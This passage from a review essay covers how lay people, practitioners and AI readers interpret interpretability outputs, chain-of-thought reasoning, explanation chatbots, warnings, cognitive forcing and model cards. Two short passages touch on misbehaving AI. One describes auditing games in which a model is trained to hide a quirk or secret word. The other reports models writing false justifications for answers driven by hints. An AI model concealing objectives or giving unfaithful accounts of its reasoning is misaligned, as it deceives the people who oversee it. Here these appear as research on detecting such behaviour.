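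Ten of the 13 participants had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and many had trouble connecting the logit lens heatmap to the model. They were also confused that the model predicts a next word at every position in the prompt, not only at the end. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting but struggled to generalise from it. One gave the model a list of male and female pairs ending in "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer predicted "co", presumably for "copilot". The participant was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". This caution was justified, because the logit lens doesn't show whether the model uses the words it displays, and one prompt can't establish a general stereotype.

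Lincroft and colleagues drew five design challenges from this workshop, earlier research and the techniques themselves:

| Challenge | How it affects a newcomer |
|---|---|
| Internal activity has no readable form | The usual plots assume knowledge of how the model is built |
| An intervention is only part of an experiment | The user also has to find suitable prompts and interpret the result |
| An informative result can look like a malfunction | If a patch changes nothing, the tool may seem broken |
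| Results don't display their own limits | One patch supports a claim about one place in one pair of prompts |
| The model differs from familiar chatbots | It may lack chat training, memory and access to other tools |

PatchLens replaces the heatmap with a grid of readable words, and users patch the model by dragging a cell from one grid to another. The researchers compared it with Transformer Explainer, an interactive tool that teaches how language models are built. Sixty-one people without a background in AI each used one of the two, then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

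| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 13) | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand (median, 0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

The difference in correct answers is inconclusive, as PatchLens could plausibly lead to anywhere from 2.8 fewer correct answers than Transformer Explainer to 0.3 more. One question relied on the term "weights", which only Transformer Explainer teaches, and Transformer Explainer users also began with more interest in AI. The difference in mental demand was clearer. PatchLens users complained more about the controls, while Transformer Explainer users complained more about jargon.

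PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher than the other group rated theirs, but got fewer answers right. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score better overall (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52). It is less clear whether people knew which of the nine topics they had understood, because 15 of the 61 gave themselves the same rating on every topic. Everyone rated themselves just after taking the test, so ratings made before it might have been less accurate.

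The test covered how language models work, not what a particular grid or patch showed, so it didn't measure whether people read PatchLens's outputs correctly. One user said of the patching feature, "I don't think I got it to work." The feature may have failed, or the patch may have run correctly and changed nothing.

### When the readers are AI systems

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help AI systems predict the model's behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number by the first value and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because the values were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed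 them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

The researchers collected 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each claim was that a particular edit to a prompt would substantially change a particular behaviour. They knew which claims were true because they had tried the edits. An AI reader then saw the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either without help or with one of three tools. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about the model's activity; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activity in prose; and a sparse autoencoder, which lists labelled features.

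| AI reader | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Each number is the chance that the reader gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the tools helped any reader, and two of the tools considerably lowered Gemini's score.

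The main reason seems to be that the outputs lacked the necessary information. They usually mentioned the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but not that this part caused the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated the causal link for three of 479 true claims (0.6%).

The tools still changed the readers' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, because it became more likely to predict no effect. Claude often seems to have treated the lack of a stated cause as evidence that there was none.

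In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma used "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Claude concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Claude had leaned towards the right answer.

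The same kinds of tools have clearly helped AI agents in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and the agent has to find it. For example, a model trained to keep a word secret may have internal activity related to that word even when the prompt doesn't contain it, so an agent can find the secret by looking for concepts that don't belong in the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, but it is hard to tell which of many details matters. A tool may therefore give an auditor useful clues about a hidden objective but little help in explaining a coding mistake.

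Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a model's behaviour. Older Claude models, given only a description of the behaviour, included that cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. These results suggest that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than producing them, but four cases are too few to dismiss the argument that interpretability tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses to test. The main test also excluded patching and other interventions, because these would come close to running the experiment whose result the reader had to predict. A human expert might use the outputs differently from an AI reader.

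### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People often misjudge how the steps in this text depend on one another, even though it seems to need no special training to read. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited online. Each answered 50 questions about how two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved simple maths problems. For each question, they read the reasoning up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change the target.

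The researchers found the right answers by removing one sentence at a time and having the model write the target sentence again. They turned off random variation, so any change came from the removal. Participants also saw the beginning of the new sentence as a hint.

Participants answered only 29% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. A scientific background, experience with AI and the time spent on a question made no measurable difference, and how well participants expected to do was unrelated to their scores. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time.

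One example shows why the task is so difficult. In a math problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model begins to plan its calculation instead. Another natural choice is the earlier sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem, but removing it doesn't change the target because the 60 is still in the problem.

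The result shows that people can't reliably predict the effect of removing a sentence, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand the argument. If a model uses a fact that appears twice, removing either copy will have no effect. Removing a remark such as "let me break this down" may change the order of the steps without changing the method or the answer. People did better with DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than with Qwen-3 (21%), so the difficulty also depends on the model.

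Levy and colleagues made participants choose one of the four sentences even if they had no idea. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests a related task, finding errors in reasoning, and its format is better because readers can answer "I cannot determine". That option could have helped Levy and colleagues separate participants who knew they were guessing from those who had confidently imagined the wrong connection.

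People also find it hard to check whether a model's reasoning is sound. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) felt overloaded by long reasoning texts and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), missing steps were the hardest errors to detect. People who overlooked an error trusted the model almost as much as people who saw correct reasoning did.

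Even someone who follows every step of a model's written reasoning can be misled, because the text may leave out what drove the answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers gave models incorrect hints and the models wrote elaborate but false justifications. Karvonen and colleagues found that many behaviours in ordinary conversations had causes that were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

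A correct answer doesn't show that the written steps are valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on reasoning texts swapped between unrelated maths problems. The models still solved 82% of problems similar to those in training, without producing a single valid derivation. They may have done useful calculations internally, so the result doesn't show that they got the answers without reasoning.

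### Measuring the influence of each step

Software could show readers which steps influenced which, so they don't have to guess. Wei and colleagues propose AttriCoT, a method that removes each sentence of the problem and the reasoning in turn and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write each later sentence. It then fits a linear model to these changes to score how important each sentence is to each later one.

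The method uses the average log probability of a sentence's tokens (words or parts of words). Suppose this average is −0.2 for a sentence in the original text and −1.4 after the software removes an earlier sentence. The drop of 1.2 means that each token has become about 3.3 times less likely on average (e<sup>1.2</sup> ≈ 3.3). A tool could draw a thick arrow between these two sentences and omit arrows for pairs with little influence.

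Such a display might also expose some omissions from the reasoning. AttriCoT scores the sentences of the prompt as well as the reasoning, so a hint in the prompt could have a strong arrow to the answer even if the reasoning never mentions it. The display couldn't show a cause that appears in neither the prompt nor the reasoning, such as something the model memorised in training.

Readers could also misread the scores when two sentences contain the same fact. Removing just one may have little effect, which could wrongly suggest that the model didn't use the fact. A version of AttriCoT also removes pairs of sentences, but its linear model adds up each sentence's separate effect, so it can't properly represent a case where either sentence is enough.

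AttriCoT's scores matched the models' behaviour better than scores from an earlier method that masks one sentence at a time, but Wei and colleagues didn't test whether AttriCoT's scores help people. Such a test would be fairer if it asked readers about changes that the scores don't directly measure, such as replacing a number in the problem. Adding the scores to Levy and colleagues' questions wouldn't settle this, because their method and AttriCoT both remove sentences, so the scores would give away many of the answers.

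## Which explanations, warnings and prompts inside a tool improve reading?

A tool can help its readers with a chatbot, a warning, a definition next to a plot, or a question they must answer before they see a result. Researchers have tested all of these, but most experiments measured how much people liked the help or how often they followed a model's advice. Fewer checked whether people read the output correctly. Of those, the best controlled test evaluated the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that Xuan and colleagues built to stop people from drawing conclusions an output can't support.

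### How the Explanation Navigator works

The reader sees a credit applicant's details, the model's score and one output, such as a set of ICE curves, and can type questions about them. For each question, the software goes through four steps:

1. Identify what the reader wants to know.
2. Check whether the output on the screen can answer that.
3. If it can't, explain why not.
4. Display an output that does answer the question, and explain why it is suitable.

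Suppose the reader is looking at ICE curves and asks which factor mattered most. The Navigator replies that the curves show how the score would respond to a change, not how much each feature contributed to it. It then adds a SHAP chart, which ranks the features by contribution, and keeps the ICE curves on the screen so the reader can compare the two. If the curves can answer a question, the Navigator answers it directly without adding another chart.

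A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the questions and writes the replies, using an entry that Xuan and colleagues wrote for each type of output. Each entry explains the output's purpose, how the software produces it and which conclusions it can't support, including mistakes they had seen in their nine interviews. Ordinary code calculates the SHAP values and curves, which reduces the risk of invented numbers. The language model can still choose the wrong output. It chose a suitable one for 83 of 100 sampled questions.

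The third and fourth steps draw on research into how people give up false beliefs. Teaching someone the correct fact often doesn't replace a misconception, because the old belief stays in memory and they may keep using it. People revise their beliefs more successfully when they have the old and new ideas in mind together and see that they conflict. A "refutation text" therefore states the mistaken belief, explains why it is wrong and gives the correct account. In an experiment by Rich and colleagues that the Navigator's designers cite, corrections worked better when they included a supporting explanation than when they only stated that the belief was wrong.

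When a reader has a false belief about what a chart can show, the Navigator responds with an answer from a different chart. This differs somewhat from an ordinary refutation text, which replaces a false belief with a true one about the same subject. A reader could accept the Navigator's answer and still misread the first chart next time, so a test without the chatbot was needed to check whether readers had learned to read that chart correctly.

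### The experiment with 316 people

The participants were lay people recruited online, and 71% rated their knowledge of AI as less than moderate. About half saw SHAP charts and the rest saw ICE curves. Xuan and colleagues randomly split each half into three groups of 51 to 54 people. One group had only the output and a brief note about what it shows. Another had a chatbot that explained the output's limits but never displayed a different output, so it stopped after the third step. The last group had the full Navigator.

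All participants looked at the output for two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Participants could answer four of these questions from the output. The correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Brief note only | Chatbot that explains limits | Full Navigator |
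|---|---|---|---|
| **SHAP chart** | | | |
| Answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| All questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| **ICE curves** | | | |
| Answerable questions (calculated from the other rows) | 76% | 72% | 89% |
| Unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| All questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Two of the overall scores for SHAP don't match the separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the overall scores should be about 44% for the brief note and 72% for the Navigator. The gain is about 27 points with either the reported or the corrected scores, so the error hardly affects the conclusion.

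People with only the brief note did about as well as random guessing on the unanswerable questions about SHAP, and worse than that on those about ICE curves. The note, a short description of what an output shows, was clearly not enough. It may have helped a little, but there is no way to tell from this study because every group that worked without a chatbot had it. An explanation of the limits raised scores on the unanswerable questions by 21 points for SHAP and 18 for ICE. A second output added a further 16 and 26 points. People who used the full Navigator still got more than a third of these questions wrong.

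It isn't obvious why seeing a second output should help people recognise the limits of the first. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast makes the limits clearer, but a simpler possibility is that people remember which chart answered which question.

People's ratings did not reflect these gains. The three groups gave the output similar ratings for ease of understanding. People who had only learned the limits of the SHAP chart rated it as less detailed than people with the brief note did, even though they had become better at reading it. A company that judged the chatbot by such ratings might remove the teaching that improved people's reading.

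### Other possible reasons for the gains

The groups with a chatbot took about 16 minutes over the whole study, while the others took ten. The chatbot groups also had to think up questions, which may have made them look at the output more closely whatever the chatbot replied. The extra time and the need to think up questions can't easily explain why the full Navigator did better than the chatbot that only explained limits, because people asked each chatbot about 12 questions over about seven minutes.

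The instructions are a more serious concern. Those for the chatbot groups were to find out what the output "can or cannot provide", and they included sample questions very close to those in the test. One sample question was whether the chart shows the most important factors for this applicant or for all applicants, and a test question was whether one factor was the most important for all applicants. Everyone knew from the introduction that they would have to judge whether the chart gave enough information, but only the chatbot groups practised doing it.

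People who used the full Navigator did better on the answerable questions with both outputs, so they had become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If they had only learned to answer "cannot tell" whenever they were unsure, they would have done worse on the answerable questions. The evidence is less clear for people who learned only the limits of ICE curves. The published figures imply that they scored four points lower on answerable questions than people with the brief note, which could be a sign of too much caution. But the same figures imply a 17-point gap between this group and the full Navigator group, and Xuan and colleagues report that this difference was not significant, so one of the figures may be wrong.

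People may also have memorized which kinds of question the SHAP chart covers instead of learning a general principle. The chart could be used to answer two of the five kinds, and the same five came up for both test applicants. Memorizing such a short list would help a data scientist who looks at SHAP charts every day, but it would be no use with an unfamiliar output, which the study didn't test.

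No group received a suitable second output without an explanation of the first one's limits. The researchers left this group out because, in their interviews, showing a second output alone hadn't reliably corrected people who had already committed to wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows that a second output helps beyond an explanation of the limits, but not whether people still need the explanation once they have the right output. This matters to tool makers because adding a second plot is much easier than adding a chatbot with a carefully written entry for each output.

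The test also came straight after the practice. Since old beliefs stay in memory, some misreadings may return within days, and only a later test could show how many.

### Text next to the plot

Explanatory text is much easier to add to a tool than a chatbot. *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested it with 80 lay people in a laboratory. Participants advised a fictional customer about the price a model had set for her car insurance. Each feature appeared on a card with its SHAP value, converted into an effect on the price.

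Some participants also got three kinds of context. A text above the cards described how the model sets prices and how to read the cards. On each card, an insurance expert explained how that feature generally affects prices. An extra card stated that the model doesn't use gender, since customers might suspect that it does. Separately, some participants could sort the cards and look up the price for other feature values, such as a different car. Participants judged 22 statements as true or false, or answered "I don't know". Some statements tested whether participants realised that a feature could affect another customer's price differently.

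| | Neither | Exploration only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 22) | 14.4 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 6) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

On average, people with context got 1.15 more answers right than people without it (p = 0.06). The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 2.4 answers. Text may help a little, but this result is far weaker than the Navigator's. People could look at the interface while answering, so the study doesn't show whether they learned anything they could use without it.

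Exploration made people more satisfied but no better at answering questions. Bove and colleagues note that in an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, interaction improved understanding but not satisfaction. Bove's team suggests that people expect so little openness from insurers that any explanation pleases them. Satisfaction was a poor guide to understanding in both studies.

Bove and colleagues added all three kinds of context together, so their study can't show which one mattered. The expert's general remarks carry a risk that the other two don't, because people may answer from general knowledge and look less closely at the SHAP value. For example, a remark that experienced drivers usually pay less may be true of insurance in general but false of this model for this customer.

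Language models can now write text to explain each plot. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compares SHAP plots alone, plots with generic text, and plots with case-specific text. Lay people rated plots with generic text as easier to understand than plots alone, and plots with case-specific text as easiest. Experts saw little difference between the two kinds of text and preferred short text, because they felt they could read the plots directly. These results are only ratings, and the experts may have overestimated their ability to read the plots.

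### Chatbots that make people trust the model more

A chatbot lets people ask for the explanation they want, but it can make a model more persuasive. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications. Of these participants, 77.5% had no background in machine learning. They first decided alone, then saw advice from a model that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decisions.

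One group saw only the advice. A second group also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals. Three more groups got the same explanations through a chat. In the simplest chat, people chose questions from menus. Another drew their attention to the three features they had relied on in their own first decision. The last used GPT-4 and let them ask anything.

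| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu chat | Chat about own reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Changed a wrong answer when the model was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Every form of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct decision for wrong advice. The GPT-4 chat had the worst result, significantly worse than the dashboard's. The researchers added the chat after they had preregistered their main experiment, so that comparison is more exploratory than the others. Final decisions did not differ significantly, partly because people who followed the model more often also corrected more of their own mistakes.

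The study measured reliance more than reading. Its one objective measure of understanding compared the three features participants considered most important with the SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the ranking least closely. However, someone who read the SHAP chart correctly but thought the model was using the wrong features would also score low.

He et al. built chats that answered questions with suitable explanations but did not check for conclusions that an explanation couldn't support. People spent far longer with these chats than with the Navigator and became less careful about wrong advice. Extra time with a chatbot is therefore not enough to make people critical, so it is somewhat less likely that time alone produced the Navigator's gains. Nobody has shown that the Navigator makes people rely on a model more sensibly, because its test included no decisions.

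### Warnings

A tool can show the same notice with every plot or show a warning only when it detects a problem. People want this kind of information. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), experts and end users rated what they needed from explanations. Their ratings suggest that explanations meant to help with decisions should include their own limitations as well as the model's uncertainty. Giving people the information they ask for may not change how they read a tool's output, though.

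The brief note in the Navigator experiment is the closest thing in these tests to a fixed notice, and people who had only that note still made most of the mistakes. The note described what the output shows but didn't warn against particular conclusions. A warning such as "These values do not show what would happen if you changed a feature" might have worked better. A fixed notice also has to cover every likely misreading at once or leave some out, while a chatbot can respond to the one a reader is about to make.

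*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a warning that showed a simulated AI's confidence only when that confidence was low. Participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the AI's advice. Those who got the warning did not do significantly better than those who saw the advice and an explanation without it. With roughly 44 people using each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The warning was also about whether the advice was right, so the result is only indirect evidence about warnings against misreading a plot.

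A tool could calculate when a plot is likely to mislead. For dependence plots, it could measure how thick the clouds are and warn the reader only when they are too thick for the natural reading. Günther and colleagues propose putting the results of such checks on explanation cards. A rare warning may also hold people's attention better than a constant one. The experiments described here were too short to show whether readers get used to a notice and stop reading it.

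In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) built warnings about data quality into a dashboard for improving a diabetes model. The software checked for problems such as extreme values, redundant records and correlated features, and combined them into a quality score, labelled "poor" below 50 and "good" above 80. Seventy healthcare experts each used one of three dashboards: one about the data, which included this score, one with feature importance and decision rules, or one combining both. Those with the combined dashboard improved the model most, although they reported a higher mental load. This suggests that information about the data complements explanations of the model. But the warnings appeared alongside several other displays, so the result doesn't isolate their effect, and how much the experts improved the model doesn't show how accurately they read each display.

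### Making readers think first

People may read a plot carelessly because they settle for the first plausible answer. "Cognitive forcing" is meant to prevent this by making them stop and think before they can accept a result. Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms with 199 lay people. One form required participants to click a button to see the AI's advice, another required them to make their own choice first, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for the advice. The comparison groups saw the advice and its explanation immediately.

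The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it with a similar-tasting one. The AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

| Ingredient that people chose to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right one, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's choice, when the AI was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
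| Right one, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With forcing, people made the right choice more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, but they did much better on these questions with no AI at all. Forcing made almost no difference to the overall result. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% with forcing. Forcing seems to have made people more doubtful of good advice as well as bad.

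Forcing reduced satisfaction less than people often assume. Participants rated the versions with forcing as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also gave them lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, but those differences could be due to chance. But people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, trusted and liked the versions with forcing significantly less.

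Buçinca and colleagues warn that cognitive forcing mainly benefits people high in need for cognition and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, only people high in this trait became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient. But both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for those high in the trait and from 9% to 26% for the rest.

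Later tests show that the kind of prompt matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and three groups answered short questions about the plan before they reviewed the draft. The first group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, the second had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and the third answered both kinds of question. A fourth group had no prompt.

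Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and it didn't increase mental load. Combining the prompts didn't seem to help and may have done harm. Yet people considered the question about changing a step more helpful than the one about assumptions, which is another reason not to choose prompts by popularity. The prompt about assumptions could be adapted to plots by asking readers what must be true of the model for their conclusion to follow. For example, a reader who wants to increase a feature because its SHAP value is negative is assuming that increasing the feature would raise the score.

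*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a 373-person experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence in which three forms of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition. The same review covers five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Forcing people to stop may therefore do little if they have no easy way to check the result. The full Navigator gives readers a reason to doubt their conclusion and an output they can check it against.

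### Plots that show interactions

A better plot could prevent some misreadings without extra text. A dependence plot can show risk rising with age even for patients whose predicted risk falls with age, because it displays only one feature's SHAP values. To address this, the tool presented in *FINCH* adds features to a plot one at a time. It first draws the average prediction at each age for all patients. It then draws a second line for patients who resemble the patient being examined on another feature, such as angina, and shades the difference between the lines.

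In the earlier heart disease example, the tool would draw these lines:

| Predicted risk | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 25 | 33 |
| Patients with angina, if the two effects simply added up | 34 | 42 |
| Patients with angina | 40 | 36 |

Angina raises the average prediction from 29 to 38, so the middle line is the top line plus 9. The difference between the middle and bottom lines is the interaction, which is +6 for young patients and −6 for old ones. A reader can see at once that the predicted risk falls with age for patients with angina.

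The tool uses only real cases, so readers aren't misled by impossible combinations such as a July day in winter. But each line compares different people, which can mislead readers in another way. Older patients may also have higher blood pressure, so a line could rise with age even if the model ignores age. Readers still need an ICE curve to see how the prediction for one patient would change with age. The cases in each group can also become less similar as the reader adds features, because the software includes at least 50 cases per group. It shows how the cases are distributed so that readers can judge how similar they are.

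### Which aids have practitioners tested?

Practitioners have tested few of these aids, and rarely against a comparison group. Five machine learning experts tried the tool in *FINCH*, first through guided tasks and then alone on diabetes data. They rated its usability 82 out of 100 but had trouble with the view of interactions, which the researchers concluded might need a thorough redesign or a longer tutorial. One participant also misread another view, thinking a band around the line showed how uncertain the model was about its prediction, when it actually shows how widely the predictions for similar cases vary.

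We can't tell whether the tutorial in that study helped, because every participant had it. The same is true of the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, where people could consult a tutorial throughout and still often misdescribed the axes. A tutorial that readers can open may help less than one that makes them practise and corrects their mistakes, but testing this would require comparing groups given different tutorials. Interactive dashboards have been tested more fairly with practitioners, and they did not improve accuracy.

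Practitioners can use explanations successfully for some tasks. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) studied how practitioners debug computer vision models, and two thirds of them identified bugs. The practitioners combined visual and textual explanations in no standard order, so the researchers called for interfaces that guide people through the process. The Navigator offers this kind of guidance, but most of its 316 test readers were non-technical. Practitioners know more about how outputs are made, so they may need fewer corrections, but they may also be more confident in their misreadings, like the data scientists who compared the signs of LIME and SHAP explanations. Testing the Navigator on practitioners would require harder questions, such as whether two methods really disagree when their explanations have opposite signs.

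## What can documentation and checklists achieve on their own?

Sometimes readers need a fact that isn't in the output, and a better plot wouldn't help. Kaur and colleagues filled in missing ages with 38, which caused a spike in the resulting curve. Nobody can tell the cause from the curve alone, but one line in the model's documentation would explain it. Similarly, an auditor who sees a low bar for race needs to know whether someone merged the racial categories before training.

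Documentation in a separate file helps someone read a plot only if six conditions hold. Someone must have written it, it must contain the relevant fact, and it must apply to that plot. The reader must open it, understand it and remember it when looking at the plot. If each condition held 80% of the time when the earlier ones did (an invented figure), the guidance would work in 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%, of cases. Guidance printed on the output itself doesn't have to be opened or remembered, so four conditions would remain and the figure would rise to about 41%. There is much better evidence on whether documentation exists than on whether anyone uses it.

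### How complete model cards are

The usual document is a model card, a short text published with a model to describe its purpose, training, test results and limitations. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, displays each card on its model's page. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 43% had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections were filled in.

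| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

A note about filled-in ages would belong in a model card's training section. But only a third of training sections discussed the training data, so about a quarter of cards, and a tenth of models, discussed it there. Far fewer would mention a detail as small as a replacement value.

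More models now have model cards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models have one, with a median length of 238 words. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found a similar share, with over 31% of models lacking a card in March 2025.

It is harder to say whether the cards have become more complete, because the answer depends heavily on how researchers count. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found evaluation metrics in over 90% of the 100 cards they analysed, while Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in only 47% of the most downloaded cards. The two studies used different samples and different standards, with Mamirov and colleagues counting even a superficial mention.

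In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool converts a model's page into a standard inventory and scores how many fields it could fill. On average it filled 19.5% of the model-card fields. It found training datasets for 39% of the models and a meaningful description for only 211 of them, or 0.2%. The typical card is a couple of hundred words long, so the tool probably missed many descriptions that a person would have found, and 19.5% is best treated as a low estimate.

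The same study's average overall score, 54 out of 100, looks much better, partly because every model got the 20 points for required fields, such as a serial number and a format version. A company that set a target for this score could raise its score without telling readers anything they need.

Information on a model card can be hard to find because section names vary. Mamirov and colleagues counted 97 different names for sections about usage and 52 for sections about evaluation. About 40% of the cards also didn't mention uses that the model was unsuitable for.

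Software often writes the documentation that does exist. In Liang and colleagues' data, tools for building models had automatically generated 85% of the sections on environmental impact, while most other sections were becoming rarer. This is an argument for having the training software record, for example, that it filled in 4,000 missing ages with the value 38, instead of relying on an analyst to remember. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) takes the milder approach of nudging authors while they write.

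Even a perfect model card would be of limited help, because it describes the model rather than the plot the reader has to interpret. A reader can know exactly how a bank trained its model and still mistake a SHAP value for a prediction. Only about a fifth of the cards that Mamirov and colleagues analysed dealt with interpretability at all.

### Whether anyone reads it

The best evidence on practitioners comes from Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment, in which people without ready-made plots answered more questions correctly than people with them. Those without the plots were also far more likely to say, when asked at the end, that they had read additional documentation about the data, the model or the tools.

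They also wrote far more code, so reading the documentation may not be what made them more accurate. Separating these causes would require a comparison of readers and non-readers within the same group, and Kaur and colleagues don't report one. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because conscientious people probably read more and answer more carefully anyway.

The experiment is better evidence about what makes people stop reading. Every notebook described the data and the model, and the groups with tools also got an overview of their tool. Given finished plots, most people apparently felt they had enough information. This is a problem for anyone who relies on documentation, because the documentation is supposed to explain those plots.

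Results for the optional hints are consistent with this. The hints were one click away from each question, and some explained how to interpret the outputs. People who rated their setup as more usable opened fewer hints, about 0.6 fewer for each point on the scale. This may partly reflect a difference between the groups, since people with static plots liked their tools and opened few hints. Still, it fits the idea that people look for help when a tool feels difficult. They may therefore not look for it when they misread an output, because a misreading often feels easy.

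Dashboard users opened many guidance hints but were still no more accurate than people with static plots. The dashboards were harder to use, though, so their users might have been less accurate without the hints.

Liang and colleagues ran the only experiment here that added documentation and measured its effect. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in a batch of 16 models, significantly more than in a control group. In the other batch, of 26 models, they rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group.

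The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden the effect in the larger batch. But they added the two batches a week apart and followed each for three weeks, so the holiday fell within both periods and can't easily explain why only one batch gained. Even if cards attract users, a download is not evidence that anyone read or understood the limitations.

### Understanding, remembering and applying it

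There is very little direct evidence on the last three steps. In Kaur's 2020 survey, people misdescribed the score axis despite the tutorial. The guides to t-SNE and UMAP maps are a more realistic case because researchers could study them at leisure, but unsuitable uses remained common in papers published afterwards. Neither result shows which step failed. People may not have opened the guidance, or may have read it, agreed with it and not thought of it when a plot seemed to have an obvious meaning.

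Guidance can also be correct in general and wrong for the case at hand. Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers rarely update documentation when they update a model, so a reader may be using an outdated description to interpret a current plot. A general warning, such as "A dependence plot may not show the effect of changing a feature", can be true without helping a doctor decide whether it applies to a particular plot. A doctor who always heeds the warning will lose the cases where the plot is a good guide, and one who usually ignores it will also ignore it when it matters.

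### A card for one decision

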